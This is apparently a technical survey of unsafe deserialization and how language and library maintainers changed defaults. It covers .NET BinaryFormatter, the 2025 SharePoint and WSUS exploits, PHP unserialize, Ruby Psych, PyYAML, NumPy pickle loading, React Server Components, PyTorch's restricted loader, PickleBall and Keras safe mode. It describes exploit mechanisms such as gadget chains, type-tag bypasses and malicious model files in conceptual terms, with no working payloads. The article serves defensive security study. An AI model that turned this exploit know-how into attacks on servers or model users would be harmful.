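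DevExpress, which sells ready-made parts for desktop programs, began moving away from BinaryFormatter early. Its *Updates On Microsoft's BinaryFormatter Obsoletion Strategy* (2023) describes moving all its decisions about serialization into one secured place, partly because its code has to run on many versions of both .NET branches. The migration still affected customers because it changed how rows are copied from a table. According to DevExpress' *Component changes due to the deprecation of BinaryFormatter*, copying used to put the underlying objects on the clipboard, where a program could retrieve them.

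Infragistics left more of the work to its customers. Many of its Windows Forms controls have save and load functions that rely on BinaryFormatter. Infragistics' *Binary Formatter in NET 9* tells customers who want to keep using those functions to install the unsupported package and turn on the unsafe setting. Doing this to save a table's layout also enables BinaryFormatter for every other library in the program.

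Critics had expected something like this. DevClass quotes a developer who feared that companies would install the package, tell their security scanners to ignore it, and put off the migration, possibly forever.

Download figures give those fears some support. *System.Runtime.Serialization.Formatters 11.0.0*, a page on NuGet, the main .NET package site, shows 309,442 downloads of the .NET 11 version within weeks of its release on 10 November 2026. Seven updates for .NET 10, released between June and November, have about 889,000 downloads, while the matching updates for .NET 9 have only about 43,000. Most recent downloads are therefore for releases newer than .NET 9, which is unexpected for a stopgap meant for people who couldn't finish migrating in time for .NET 9.

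Download counts don't measure the number of users, because automated systems may fetch a package every time they build a program, and one busy project can account for thousands of downloads. NuGet also lists 278 packages that depend on this one, but some are old libraries that probably refer to versions from years before the removal, when the package was an ordinary part of .NET Core. The figures show that the package is still in regular use two years after the removal, but not how many programs load BinaryFormatter data from untrusted sources.

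### SharePoint and the older framework

BinaryFormatter still works without a separate package on .NET Framework, as it always has, though Microsoft advises against using it there too. According to DevClass, removing it would break customers' code and parts of the framework itself, including Windows Forms and Web Forms, an older system for building websites. Microsoft's own server products run on .NET Framework, and Dorrans acknowledged that BinaryFormatter had led to remote code execution flaws in Exchange, SharePoint and Azure DevOps.

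One of the largest attacks of 2025 targeted SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents internally. In May, a team from Viettel Cyber Security broke into it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest by combining a login bypass with a deserialization flaw, according to Rapid7. Microsoft released fixes for both flaws on 8 July, but attackers got past them. WeLiveSecurity's *ToolShell* dates wide exploitation from 17 July, by groups ranging from petty criminals to state-backed hackers. The flaw that let them run code is CVE-2025-53770.

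Kaspersky's *ToolShell* traces the code execution to XML inside a binary wrapper. A SharePoint routine called BinarySerialization unpacked a DataSet, a .NET class for holding tables, whose XML contents included type tags naming the types of their own elements. SharePoint checked these tags against an allowlist, but the check failed to recognise a dangerous type in one arrangement. Replacing only the outer binary format would probably not have fixed this, because the same XML could have arrived in a different wrapper.

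The first fix marked one SharePoint component as unsafe instead of correcting that check. The change took effect only if an administrator ran a configuration tool by hand, a step that Microsoft's security guidance for the flaw did not mention. The update of 20 July corrected the check itself. Kaspersky found the attack almost identical to one on CVE-2020-1147, a flaw in SharePoint and .NET Framework from five years earlier, and considers the 2025 update a revised fix for that older flaw. This is good evidence for Microsoft's own warning that type filters may fail to stop attacks.

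Kaspersky detected attacks on governments, banks, manufacturers, and farming and forestry businesses in Egypt, Jordan, Russia, Vietnam and Zambia. The list of countries probably reflects where Kaspersky has customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that a group it calls Storm-2603 used the flaws to install the Warlock ransomware. The flaws affected servers that organisations ran themselves but not Microsoft's hosted version. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told organisations to disconnect internet-facing servers if they could not turn on a Windows feature that scans incoming content for malware.

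The attackers also stole cryptographic secrets from the servers, according to Trend Micro's *Proactive Security for CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771 SharePoint Attacks*, which links the attacks to abuse of ViewState. ViewState is data that a web page built on .NET Framework sends to the visitor's browser and later gets back. The server signs it with a secret key and deserializes any returned data that has a valid signature. Owners of servers that attackers had already entered therefore had to change the keys as well as install the update.

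### Windows Server Update Services

Three months later attackers turned to Windows Server Update Services (WSUS), which companies use to distribute Microsoft's updates to their computers. CVE-2025-59287, which has a severity score of 9.8, let attackers without a login run code with full control of the server. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reports that Microsoft's patch of 14 October 2025 did not fully fix the flaw and that an emergency update followed on 23 October. Sophos' *Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) vulnerability abused to harvest sensitive data* reports that researchers published a technical analysis and working attack code between the two updates. Attacks began within hours of the emergency update, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited the next day.

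Researchers disagree about which deserializer was responsible. Unit 42 describes two routes, one through an authorization cookie that WSUS deserialized with BinaryFormatter, and one through the WSUS reporting service, which used SoapFormatter. SoapFormatter has the same basic design as BinaryFormatter but writes XML. Huntress' *Exploitation of Windows Server Update Services Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2025-59287)* attributes the attacks the firm saw on four customers to the cookie. But Horizon3's *CVE-2025-59287* says the CVE number covers only the SoapFormatter problem. It credits the security firm CODE WHITE with discovering that Microsoft's October updates had accidentally introduced that code. Public reports may have conflated two separate flaws. If Horizon3 is right, Microsoft added a new deserialization flaw to WSUS almost a year after removing BinaryFormatter from .NET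 9.

Unit 42 found about 5,500 WSUS servers reachable from the internet, which is not a count of compromised servers. The number is small because WSUS is off by default and normally serves only a company's internal network. The attackers Unit 42 observed mostly collected information about user accounts and the surrounding network, which looks like preparation for further attacks. Every version of Windows Server from 2012 onwards was vulnerable if WSUS was on, including Windows Server 2025, which Microsoft released in the same month as .NET 9.

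## PHP, Ruby, Python and JavaScript

Microsoft removed BinaryFormatter from .NET. The developers of PHP, Ruby and two widely used Python libraries kept their unsafe loading functions but, in most cases, changed their default behaviour. This takes much less work than removing a function, but when the change breaks a program, its programmer can usually restore the old behaviour by editing one line.

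### PHP's unserialize

PHP, a language for building websites, stores objects with `serialize` and rebuilds them with `unserialize`. As in Java, the stored text names classes and gives the values of their fields, and attackers rely on gadget chains. PHP programmers call this attack object injection. A chain often begins with a destructor, a method that PHP runs when a program has finished with an object. If the destructor deletes a temporary file whose name is one of the stored values, whoever wrote the text decides which file the program deletes. The program doesn't have to use the object, because PHP will eventually destroy it anyway.

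Stas Malyshev, a PHP developer, proposed a filter in 2013. In the PHP proposal he accepted the usual advice to keep untrusted data away from `unserialize`, but noted that many applications depended on the function and were not going to change soon. One opponent replied that a filter would encourage people to use `unserialize` on text from visitors. The developers approved the filter by 17 votes to 6 in November 2014, and it became part of PHP 7. A programmer can now write either of these lines:

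```
$loan = unserialize($text);
$loan = unserialize($text, ["allowed_classes" => ["Loan"]]);
```

The second line creates only loan objects. If the text names any other class, PHP creates an inert placeholder that keeps the values, so the program can still write the record out again without losing anything. The first line still creates objects of any class, so the change broke no existing programs but protected them only after someone edited their code.

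WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites, has been slow to adopt PHP 7's `allowed_classes` option. chrisguitarguy submitted a request titled *Add `allowed_classes` to `maybe_unserialize` When WordPress is running on PHP 7+*, with a patch and tests, but nine years later it was still waiting for review. WordPress presumably can't choose a suitable list of allowed classes itself, because thousands of plugins by other people store their own objects through the same function.

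The filter also had a bug at first, which nikic (2016) reported in *allowed_classes only applies to outermost unserialize()*. PHP ignored the allowlist when a class called `unserialize` again while PHP was restoring one of its objects. PHP's developers have since fixed this, but their manual still warns programmers not to pass untrusted input to the function, whatever the list contains. dbrumann's *polyfill unserialize*, a package that brings the allowlist option to older versions of PHP, repeats the warning.

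Malyshev left sessions out of the filter because he thought hostile data was very unlikely to get into them. In December 2015 attackers broke into sites built with Joomla, a system for managing websites, by putting hostile data into sessions. Later that month Ohgaki (2015), in *PHP RFC*, cited Joomla's flaws as a reason for PHP to sign serialized data. He wrote that programmers could already add a signature themselves but rarely did. His proposal never got past discussion.

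A member of the security team for Drupal, a content management system, thought that the filter and the manual's warnings had not been enough. Writing as dts, this person proposed an option to make `unserialize` raise an error whenever an object would trigger one of PHP's automatic methods. A new setting would have turned this on for a whole application, but it would have been off by default.

### Archive metadata in PHP 8

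A phar file packs a PHP program into a single archive, which can carry metadata, such as a version number, as serialized text. PHP used to unserialize this metadata whenever it opened an archive, but no longer does so by default. Because PHP's ordinary file functions can look inside archives, the old behavior meant that a program could unintentionally build objects just by checking whether a file existed, even if its programmer never wrote `unserialize`. Researchers found vulnerabilities of this kind in several PHP web frameworks in 2018.

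Since version 8.0, released in 2020, PHP has rebuilt a Phar archive's metadata only when a program requests it. The developers approved this change by 25 votes to none. According to PHP's proposal (2020), typical archives hold only simple values and lists in their metadata, and many have no metadata. PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.0* considered the change unlikely to break any real application. The content management system TYPO3 could then drop its own guard against the problem, which had been running on every request, as Hader (2022) proposed in *Drop typo3/phar-stream-wrapper due to improved handling in PHP*.

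Few people wanted the old behaviour, so there was little reason to restore it. A program that explicitly reads the metadata still allows objects of any class by default.

### The Rails flaw of 2013

Ruby on Rails is a framework for building websites in Ruby. On 8 January 2013 its developers announced a flaw that affected every version. Rails automatically converted text in a request into other types, such as numbers. An XML request could also mark a value to be read as YAML, a text format that programmers mostly use for settings. Ruby's YAML reader, Psych, accepted type tags that name Ruby classes, so an outsider could use a feature meant for numbers and dates to load Ruby objects.

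CERT/CC's *Ruby on Rails Action Pack framework insecurely typecasts YAML and Symbol XML* (2013) gave the flaw, CVE-2013-0156, the maximum severity score of 10 and noted that attack code was already public. Rails' developers released four updated versions on the day of the announcement. For sites that couldn't update immediately, Patterson (2013), in *Multiple vulnerabilities in parameter parsing in Action Pack*, explained how to disable XML requests, or only the conversions to YAML and to symbols (Ruby's type for short names). Patterson wrote that no fix existed for sites that had chosen to accept whole requests in YAML, and that their owners must disable that feature.

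A developer of Gollum, a program for running wikis, had the same problem in his own software and emailed Thomas Sawyer, who had contributed the code. The developer had not known that Ruby's `YAML.load` could run code when given text from users. Sawyer told Ruby's developers about this in *Feature #7677* to support adding a mode that would read YAML without building objects. Patterson first answered that programs could parse the text and inspect the result themselves. In May 2013 he added a function for the purpose, `safe_load`, according to a change log in a CentOS package of Ruby.

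### Psych 4

The plain `load` function remained unsafe for another eight years, until Psych 4.0 made it behave much like `safe_load` in May 2021. The stated reason was that "too many applications" mistakenly used `load` with untrusted data (quoted in lzap, 2021).

Just before this, Psych's maintainers had added a third function, `unsafe_load`, to the older version. According to Ruby (2021), they did this so that projects could upgrade in steps. A project could try version 4, go back if something broke, decide for each call whether the data was trustworthy, and then try again.

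Plenty did break. In YAML, the library's loan record looks like this:

```
title: Middlemarch
due: 2026-12-05
```

YAML recognises the second value as a date, and the old `load` returned it as one. Psych 4 raises an error, because its allowlist covers numbers, text, lists and a few other basic types but not dates or times. Ctrl.blog's *Ruby 3.1’s incompatible changes to its YAML module (Psych 4)* says that nearly all the author's YAML files in Ruby contain a date or time. The upgrade broke Rails, parts of Ruby's own standard library and the program that generates the blog.

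Allowing dates would have been just as safe and caused less trouble, because a date can't run code. The same is true of aliases, which let one part of a YAML file repeat another. Psych 4 rejected Rails' standard database settings file because it uses them. The argument against aliases is that they can create a list that contains itself, which may send a carelessly written program into an endless loop. Patterson was willing to allow them in plain `load`, since such attacks "have only been theoretical", but he hesitated because he was tired of security problems with YAML.

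Yui Naruse opposed including Psych 4 in Ruby 3.1 because he wanted programmers to be able to upgrade Ruby easily. Carsten Bormann pointed out that they would get Psych 4 anyway the next time they updated their libraries. Shibata later reported in *Incompatible changes with Psych 4.0.0* that he and Naruse had decided to include it and describe the incompatibility in the release notes. Most developers probably learned of the change when their programs stopped working. Ctrl.blog approved of the new default but thought that an earlier version should have printed warnings.

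Projects then had to decide what to do about each call. Boussier (2021), in *Fix ruby-master test suite (Psych 4.0.0)*, switched YAML loading in Rails' tests to `unsafe_load` because the files were trustworthy. Puppet, a server configuration tool, also planned to use the unsafe function for its files, to keep "the same behaviour" (*Replace deprecated/changed Psych YAML methods, pin rdoc*, 2022). Foreman, which also manages servers, stayed on the older Psych for a while, which Ezr called an easy workaround in *Refactor #34212*.

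`unsafe_load` is harder to justify in PaperTrail, a library that keeps a history of changes to database records, because its YAML comes from a database that other people may be able to write to. Drake (2021), in *Support Psych version 4*, used it to restore the library's old behaviour. Rails had the same weakness in database columns that store YAML, although makandra's *Change to ActiveRecord deserialization (CVE-2022-32224)* notes that an attacker would first need another flaw to write to them. Rails' developers responded with a setting that lists the classes such a column may contain. PaperTrail adopted the safe approach only after this second vulnerability. Version 13 requires anyone who stays with YAML to fill in that list, and PaperTrail recommends JSON instead.

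### PyYAML's warning and required choice

PyYAML is the most common YAML library for Python. From its first release in 2006, its `load` function could build any Python object, and the manual warned about this in bold type. The original author deliberately made `load` match what pickle can do. The library also always had a `safe_load` function for plain values. In 2017 someone obtained a CVE number for the danger in `load`, although the function worked as its developers intended.

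The maintainers took three years to settle on a different default.

| Version | What `load` does when the programmer names no loader |
|---|---|
| 3.13 and earlier | Builds any object |
| 4.1 (June 2018) | Builds only plain values; withdrawn after about two days |
| 5.1 (March 2019) | Prints a warning and uses a new loader, FullLoader |
| 6.0 (October 2021) | Stops with an error |

PyYAML 4.1 failed mostly because the maintainers had rushed it out for a new version of Python and their system for building the Windows packages didn't work. But ingydotnet (2018), in *PyYAML 4.2 Release Plan*, also wrote that he had learned only after the release that the default had changed, and that this would affect "a ton of existing code". He compared `load` to a can of gasoline that was not on fire. He thought the new default was worth having, but in a release that people had prepared for. The dangerous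 default returned, although one user in the discussion had said they would be sad to see it back.

By 2019 PyYAML's maintainers had decided that it was "not feasible" to make plain `load` as strict as `safe_load`. FullLoader was meant to accept nearly all of the old files without running code, but the maintainers had to remove one of its features in December 2019 and close another hole in March 2020, and people found more holes that July. For a time the maintainers suggested FullLoader on PyYAML's own page to programmers who wanted to stop the warning, while also telling them not to use it on untrusted data.

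In *Fully loaded*, Hardaway (2022) gave up on working out from the documentation which functions were safe and instead ran four known attacks against successive versions of the library. `safe_load` resisted all four in every version, and plain `load` resisted them after version 5.4.

The warning reached some programmers. Those at a telescope project found a number of places in their code that needed changing, according to *Update of PyYAML*. But the warning appears only where the program prints its messages, and pycharm-security's *YML100* says that web server developers often would not see it. Hostile input is most likely on web servers.

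Version 6.0 raises an error, which is harder to miss, when a programmer calls `load` without naming a loader. Even Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security problems, needed an edit, which ericwb (2021) made in *Always use a Loader in yaml.load*. The error doesn't specify which loader to use, though, and the original unsafe one is still available as `Loader`, which sounds like the ordinary choice. Hardaway found `Loader` unsafe in every version.

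Some code calls an unsafe loader on purpose. In 2021 a commenter blamed a vulnerability in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, on PyYAML's slowness to change its default loader. Another replied that TensorFlow had deliberately called `unsafe_load`, so changing the default would not have helped.

### NumPy's pickle switch

NumPy is the Python library for working with arrays, which are grids of numbers. An array normally holds numbers of one type, which NumPy can save as plain data. An array can also hold arbitrary Python objects, such as lists of different lengths, and NumPy saves these with pickle inside its own file format. Both kinds of file can have the same extension, so a person can't tell from the name whether loading a file may run code.

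Until April 2019, `numpy.load` unpickled arrays of Python objects by default. This behaviour was recorded as CVE-2019-6446, which Launchpad's *CVE 2019-6446* marks as disputed because people may have good reasons to load objects from a source they trust. NumPy's developers still turned the `allow_pickle` setting off by default in version 1.16.3, and they call this the most noticeable change in the release. The 1.16 series was the last to support Python 2.7, so users of that version got the change too. PyTorch's developers later made a similar change for model files.

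NumPy's new default blocks only arrays of objects. This disrupts users much less than Psych's new default, because most NumPy files hold only arrays of numbers, which load as before. People whose files did contain objects got the error "Object arrays cannot be loaded when allow_pickle=False". Users could learn from it why the load failed, but also which setting to change to bypass the block.

### Switching the unsafe option back on

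There seems to be no published count of how many projects turned pickle loading back on in NumPy, or switched to the unsafe loaders in Psych and PyYAML. The evidence is individual code changes and forum posts, which are a biased sample because people whose programs kept working had no reason to write anything.

TensorFlow is the most prominent NumPy example. Two months after the new default, *Fix tf.keras.dataset.mnist/reuters np v1.16.3* (Tang, 2019) set `allow_pickle=True` in the code that loads two standard practice datasets. MNIST holds handwritten digits stored as numbers, so it probably never needed pickle, unlike Reuters, which holds news stories of different lengths. TensorFlow code that NetApp (2021) distributed had the same setting for a set of film reviews. The risk in these cases is small, because TensorFlow compares each download with a stored checksum. But new programmers can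 also learn to load data from this code, and the checksum is easy to leave out.

In *ValueError*, a thread on the forum of fast.ai, which offers a machine learning course and library, a user fixed the error by editing the library's code to allow pickle. Hadzhiev gives two fixes in *Object arrays cannot be loaded when allow_pickle=False*. The first is to set `allow_pickle` to True. The second, changing the array's type, would often be better but takes more thought.

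How a library lets programmers re-enable blocked types matters as much as its new default. When Psych rejects a date, a programmer can permit dates and nothing else. NumPy allows either no objects or all of pickle, so a programmer who needs a list of lists must also accept any function that the file names. PHP's filter is precise but optional, and PyYAML offers ready-made loaders of different strictness. Psych probably has the best design of the four, because its default call is safe and allows narrow exceptions, even though its upgrade was the most painful.

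NumPy's switch also has no effect on code that uses pickle directly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of the code that researchers publish with their papers, describes programs that save the result of a slow calculation with pickle and reload it on the next run. It compares two programs with the same loading code and treats only the one exposed to something outside the author's control as risky.

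### React Server Components

JavaScript programmers mostly exchange data as JSON, so they had less reason than Java or PHP programmers to worry about deserialization. That changed when React, a JavaScript library for building the visible part of websites, gained the option to run some of that work on the server.

React's Server Functions let code in the browser call a function on the server. React turns the call into a web request, using its own protocol called Flight, and turns it back into a function call on the server. Each request carries values and also identifies the function to run, so the decoder on the server must ensure that a stranger's request cannot reach anything other than a function meant to be called this way.

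On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in how React deserializes requests sent to a server. According to React's advisory (2025), an attacker without a login could run code on the server by sending one crafted request. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. A site could be vulnerable even if its developers had written no Server Functions, as long as it supported Server Components, the wider feature. Snyk's *Security Advisory* (2025) described the attack as reliable against default configurations. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, was also affected. It briefly had a separate CVE number, which is now part of the first, according to Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components*.

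React's developers had a fix by 1 December. They spent two days working with hosting companies, which set up temporary blocks to protect customers' sites, and published the fix and the warning on 3 December. Help Net Security's *Max-severity vulnerability in React, Node.js patched, update ASAP (CVE-2025-55182)* reported no known attacks at that point, but attackers started within hours, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 December.

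Most sites could fix the flaw by installing updated packages. Unlike the changes in Ruby and NumPy, the update removed nothing that legitimate programs relied on, so developers had no reason to restore the old behaviour. The flaw was a mistake in code meant to limit what a message could do, whereas `unserialize` and PyYAML's `load` built objects from any class by design.

The protocol is still more complicated than JSON, and researchers began to look at it closely. On 11 December React (2025) announced more flaws in the same packages. These flaws let attackers crash a server or read some of its source code. They also affected the versions that had fixed the first flaw, so sites that had updated a week earlier had to update again.

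## Restricted loaders in PyTorch and Keras

NumPy's developers could turn pickle off by default because most NumPy files hold only numbers and don't need it. PyTorch writes pickle into nearly every model file, even those that contain only numbers, so its developers instead wrote a restricted loader that reads pickle but builds only the types on an allowlist. The developers of Keras, a library for building models that works closely with Google's TensorFlow, replaced most of the pickle in their files with JSON and added a setting called safe mode. Both protections are now on by default, but researchers have found flaws in each that let a file run code.

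### What the weights-only loader builds

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes a model file as a ZIP archive. The archive holds the model's numbers in separate files, and a small pickle records how to assemble them into tensors. The pickle also records which tensors share the same numbers, so that changing one after loading changes the others too.

If a programmer saves a whole model as an object, the pickle also names the model's classes. PyTorch's developers recommend saving only the "state dict", a table that pairs the name of each part of the model with its numbers. A program that loads a state dict first creates the model from its own code, then copies the numbers in.

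Rebuilding a state dict takes very few functions. According to the comments in Debian's copy of *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the restricted loader in PyTorch 1.13.1 permits PyTorch's types for tensors, their shapes, their stored numbers and trainable parameters, the functions that rebuild tensors, and `OrderedDict` from Python's standard library.

The loader has its own version of the pickle machine, which never imports anything. When a file names a function or class, this machine looks the name up in its list. If the name is there, it uses the function or class that PyTorch has already loaded, and otherwise it stops with an error. Programmers choose it with one setting:

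```
weights = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
```

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) that a user who gets the model's code from an unverified source can still end up running malicious code. But many users already have the code because it is part of a library they installed for other reasons.

### From option to default

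PyTorch 1.13, announced on 28 October 2022, was the first version with the restricted loader (PyTorch, 2022). The release notes give the loader one entry in a long list of new features and describe it as an option "enabling safe loading". It stayed optional for more than two years.

From version 2.4, PyTorch warned programmers that the default would change. In November 2024, *BC-Breaking Change* announced that the test builds had switched. It cited the general danger of pickle and a recent incident at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, where an intern had attacked large training jobs, partly by putting malicious code into model files.

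Version 2.6 brought the new default to ordinary users on 29 January 2025. PyTorch (2025) called the change an important security measure and warned that it would break existing programs. The extent of the breakage depended on what people had saved in their files.

| What the file holds | What version 2.6 does by default | What PyTorch's developers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A state dict of ordinary tensors | Loads it | No change |
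| NumPy arrays, special kinds of tensor or other objects | Stops with an error | Permit each function or class that the file needs |
| A whole model saved as an object | Stops with an error | Use the unrestricted loader |

For whole models saved as objects, then, the official advice is to turn the protection off.

The error message lists two ways to continue. The first is to use the unrestricted loader, with a note that this "will likely succeed", and the second is to permit the function or class in question. The message includes a warning that unrestricted loading can run any code in the file, and that users should do it only if they trust the source. But a person in a hurry will probably try the first option, which also takes less work.

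Permitting one class is still better than NumPy's choice between no objects and all of pickle. A programmer can permit a class for the whole program or only for a particular block of code. The second option is safer, because every file the program loads can use a class permitted for the whole program. PyTorch has a function that lists the names a file needs without loading it, but the list can omit types that are created only during loading, so a programmer may permit everything on it and still get an error.

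Two environment variables let people change how a model is loaded without editing the code that loads it. One forces restricted loading everywhere, even where a library explicitly selects the unrestricted loader. The other restores the old unrestricted default, but only for code that doesn't specify a loader. An administrator can therefore override a library such as flair, which turns the restricted loader off, but flair's models will then fail to load.

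### Flaws in the loader itself

PyTorch's developers don't promise that the restricted loader is completely safe. They say a file can still crash the program or use up the machine's resources. They try to prevent memory corruption, in which a program overwrites memory it shouldn't touch, but warn that it may still be possible. Attackers can sometimes use memory corruption to run code. Even if a file loads without errors, it may contain tensors with impossible values, which may cause the program's later calculations to write outside the memory they should use.

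The more serious flaw became public on 18 April 2025. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces a report by Ji'an Zhou, who showed that a file could run code even with the restricted loader on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

PyTorch 2.6, which made the restricted loader the default, also fixed the flaw in it nearly three months before the flaw became public. The new default therefore never exposed users to it. The flaw put people at risk if they had stayed on an older version and turned on the restricted loader themselves, as PyTorch's developers advised. Zhou wrote in the report that everyone knows the ordinary loader is unsafe, so people rely on the restricted one. On the older versions, neither loader was safe for files from untrusted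 sources.

Zhou found a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which became public on 27 January 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the loader did not properly check some of a file's pickle instructions or its description of the stored numbers, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and perhaps run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) lists the severity as 8.8. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, which affects every earlier version, including those with the new default.

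An allowlist doesn't help much against this kind of flaw because it only controls which functions a file can use. The permitted functions must still handle malformed data safely, and some of their code may be old or written for speed. The same researcher found two serious flaws within a year, which probably means few people had examined the loader closely before.

Old versions also stay in use for a long time. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in its two latest stable releases, PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable.

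A library can also lose the protection without any flaw in PyTorch's loader. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular collection of image models. A malicious weight file could run code when a user opened it with the library. Michael DePlante reported the flaw on 5 February 2026, more than a year after PyTorch 2.6 came out. The advisory, ZDI-26-523, became public on 30 July, and version 1.0.26 of the library contains the fix. As with NumPy's switch, PyTorch's new default doesn't cover libraries that override it or use pickle directly.

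### Models that the loader refuses

Some libraries override the default because the restricted loader rejects their models. Kellas and colleagues measured how often it rejects models on Hugging Face. They took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads and offered models only as pickles. They used a tool called fickling to list the functions and classes named in each file without loading it, and compared them with PyTorch's default allowlist. They could not download or analyse 74 repositories, which left 1,426.

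In 219 of these repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that was not on the list. Together, these repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the study. Their models needed only 36 unlisted functions and classes, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

Only 36 names are missing, and some would probably be harmless to add to PyTorch's allowlist. But every addition gives an attacker another part for a gadget chain against all PyTorch users, most of whom will never load the models in question. PyTorch's developers would also have to keep up with classes in other people's libraries.

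The 15.4% applies to popular repositories that offer no alternative to pickle, not to Hugging Face as a whole, where many models come in other formats. It includes repositories in which only one file fails.

In a second test, the same researchers used PyTorch's restricted loader to try to open 252 apparently harmless models made with 16 libraries. It opened every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four: flair, which processes text, PyAnnote, which processes speech, and two generations of YOLO, which recognises objects in images. Overall it opened 157 models, or 62.3%. This rate is much lower than in the survey of repositories because the researchers chose libraries that define their own kinds of model.

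Restricted loading fails for every tested model from those four libraries. Their maintainers can redesign their files, ask every user to permit a list of classes, or turn restricted loading off. Kellas and colleagues think convenience and user pressure push maintainers towards turning it off. Their evidence is mainly flair's code, so it isn't clear how many other libraries have turned it off.

### PickleBall's allowlist for each library

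A single allowlist has to suit every PyTorch user. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate one for each library. A harmless model file needs only the classes and functions that make up one type of model, and the library's source code defines that type. The program that trained the model would show more exactly what the file contains, but model publishers don't normally include it.

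PickleBall analyses the library's source code before anyone loads a model, and it does not run the code. It keeps two lists, one of the names that a file may import and a shorter one of the functions that a file may call. The analysis starts with the class of the finished model and proceeds as follows:

1. If the class has the special method that supplies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall puts that function on both lists and goes on to examine the types of the function's arguments.
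2. If the class has no such method, PickleBall puts the class on the import list only. It goes on to examine the class's subclasses and the types of its fields.
3. PickleBall repeats this for each class it discovers, until there are no new ones.

For the library's loan record, it would start with the class `Loan`, find that one field holds a date, and permit whatever is needed to rebuild a date. It would not permit a function that starts other programs, because no part of a loan uses one.

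When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the two lists. If the file names something that isn't on the import list, PickleBall puts an inert stand-in in its place and raises an error only if the program tries to use the stand-in. Model files often contain data left over from training, such as settings or output file paths, that isn't needed to use the model. Twelve of the flair models loaded only because of the stand-ins.

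In the PickleBall evaluation, a model counted as loaded if PickleBall raised no error and the model gave the same output as after an ordinary pickle load.

| Library | Models tested | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech synthesis) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
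| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from the four libraries that PyTorch's loader refuses, and even there it does well only with flair and PyAnnote. Most of the YOLO failures came from files that refer to the same library's classes by inconsistent names. The two MeloTTS models failed because they load another pickle while running, and that pickle needed something not on the list. One PyAnnote model failed because an old file named a class that the library keeps only for compatibility, and PickleBall's analysis had not recognised that class as necessary.

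Each output comparison used one test input, which might not run every part of the model. The researchers therefore ran the models that contained stand-ins on larger text, speech and image datasets. The results still matched, and no model used a stand-in.

PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models under every library's lists. PyTorch's loader blocked them all too, while the two scanners in the comparison missed some. This is good evidence of protection against the attacks people were using at the time. Earlier searches of Hugging Face with scanners had found 82 of the files, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. All 84 call functions that no model needs, which is the kind of call PickleBall blocks, and their creators had no reason to try to get around it.

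To get past PickleBall, an attacker would have to combine permitted functions into an attack, like a Java gadget chain. PickleBall doesn't prevent this, and its lists can permit more than a model needs. The flair models use 34 functions and classes and call only six functions, but PickleBall lets a flair file import 1,186 and call 62. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack of this kind on PickleBall or on PyTorch's loader, and they leave open whether one is possible. They assume the library itself is trustworthy, so PickleBall doesn't protect against malicious code in it.

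Preparing the lists took some manual work. PickleBall's underlying analysis tool could not handle some newer Python features, so the researchers edited the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each. They also copied in other code that the libraries depend on, and used PyTorch's own allowlist for the parts that came from PyTorch. They expect better analysis tools to make this manual work unnecessary.

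The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library. It would have to run again whenever a library changes, and Kellas and colleagues hope that maintainers will do this and publish the lists with each release. Loading took a median of 1.75% longer than with ordinary pickle, but the comparison used the version of the pickle machine written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so most users would probably see a larger slowdown.

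### Keras safe mode

PyTorch's restricted loader leaves a model's structure to the program's own code. A Keras file normally includes the structure, so a single call restores a complete model. The recommended format, `.keras`, is a ZIP archive with a JSON description of the model's layers, the successive steps of its calculation. Although it is JSON, the description contains type tags, as a pickle does, which name the class to build for each layer.

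A Lambda layer in Keras lets a programmer put an arbitrary Python expression into a model, for example to add a small step that Keras doesn't provide. Keras may save the expression in the model file as compiled Python code, which can then run when someone loads the file. CVE-2024-3660, from April 2024, covers this danger in Keras versions before 2.13.

Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, which is on by default and refuses to load code from Lambda layers. According to Digregorio and colleagues, nobody had obtained a CVE number for a flaw in safe mode or the `.keras` format before their study. They manually reviewed the latest Keras source code and found three ways for a file to run code with safe mode on. Their reports led to four CVE numbers.

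| Flaw | Severity | What a malicious file could do | How the developers fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 | Run functions that have nothing to do with Keras | An allowlist of modules, mostly Keras's own, in version 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | 8.6 | Misuse a Keras function to download files | Only Keras types designed for saving, plus a denylist of internal functions |
| CVE-2025-9906 | 8.6 | Misuse Keras functions to turn safe mode off, then run code | The same change as for CVE-2025-8747 |
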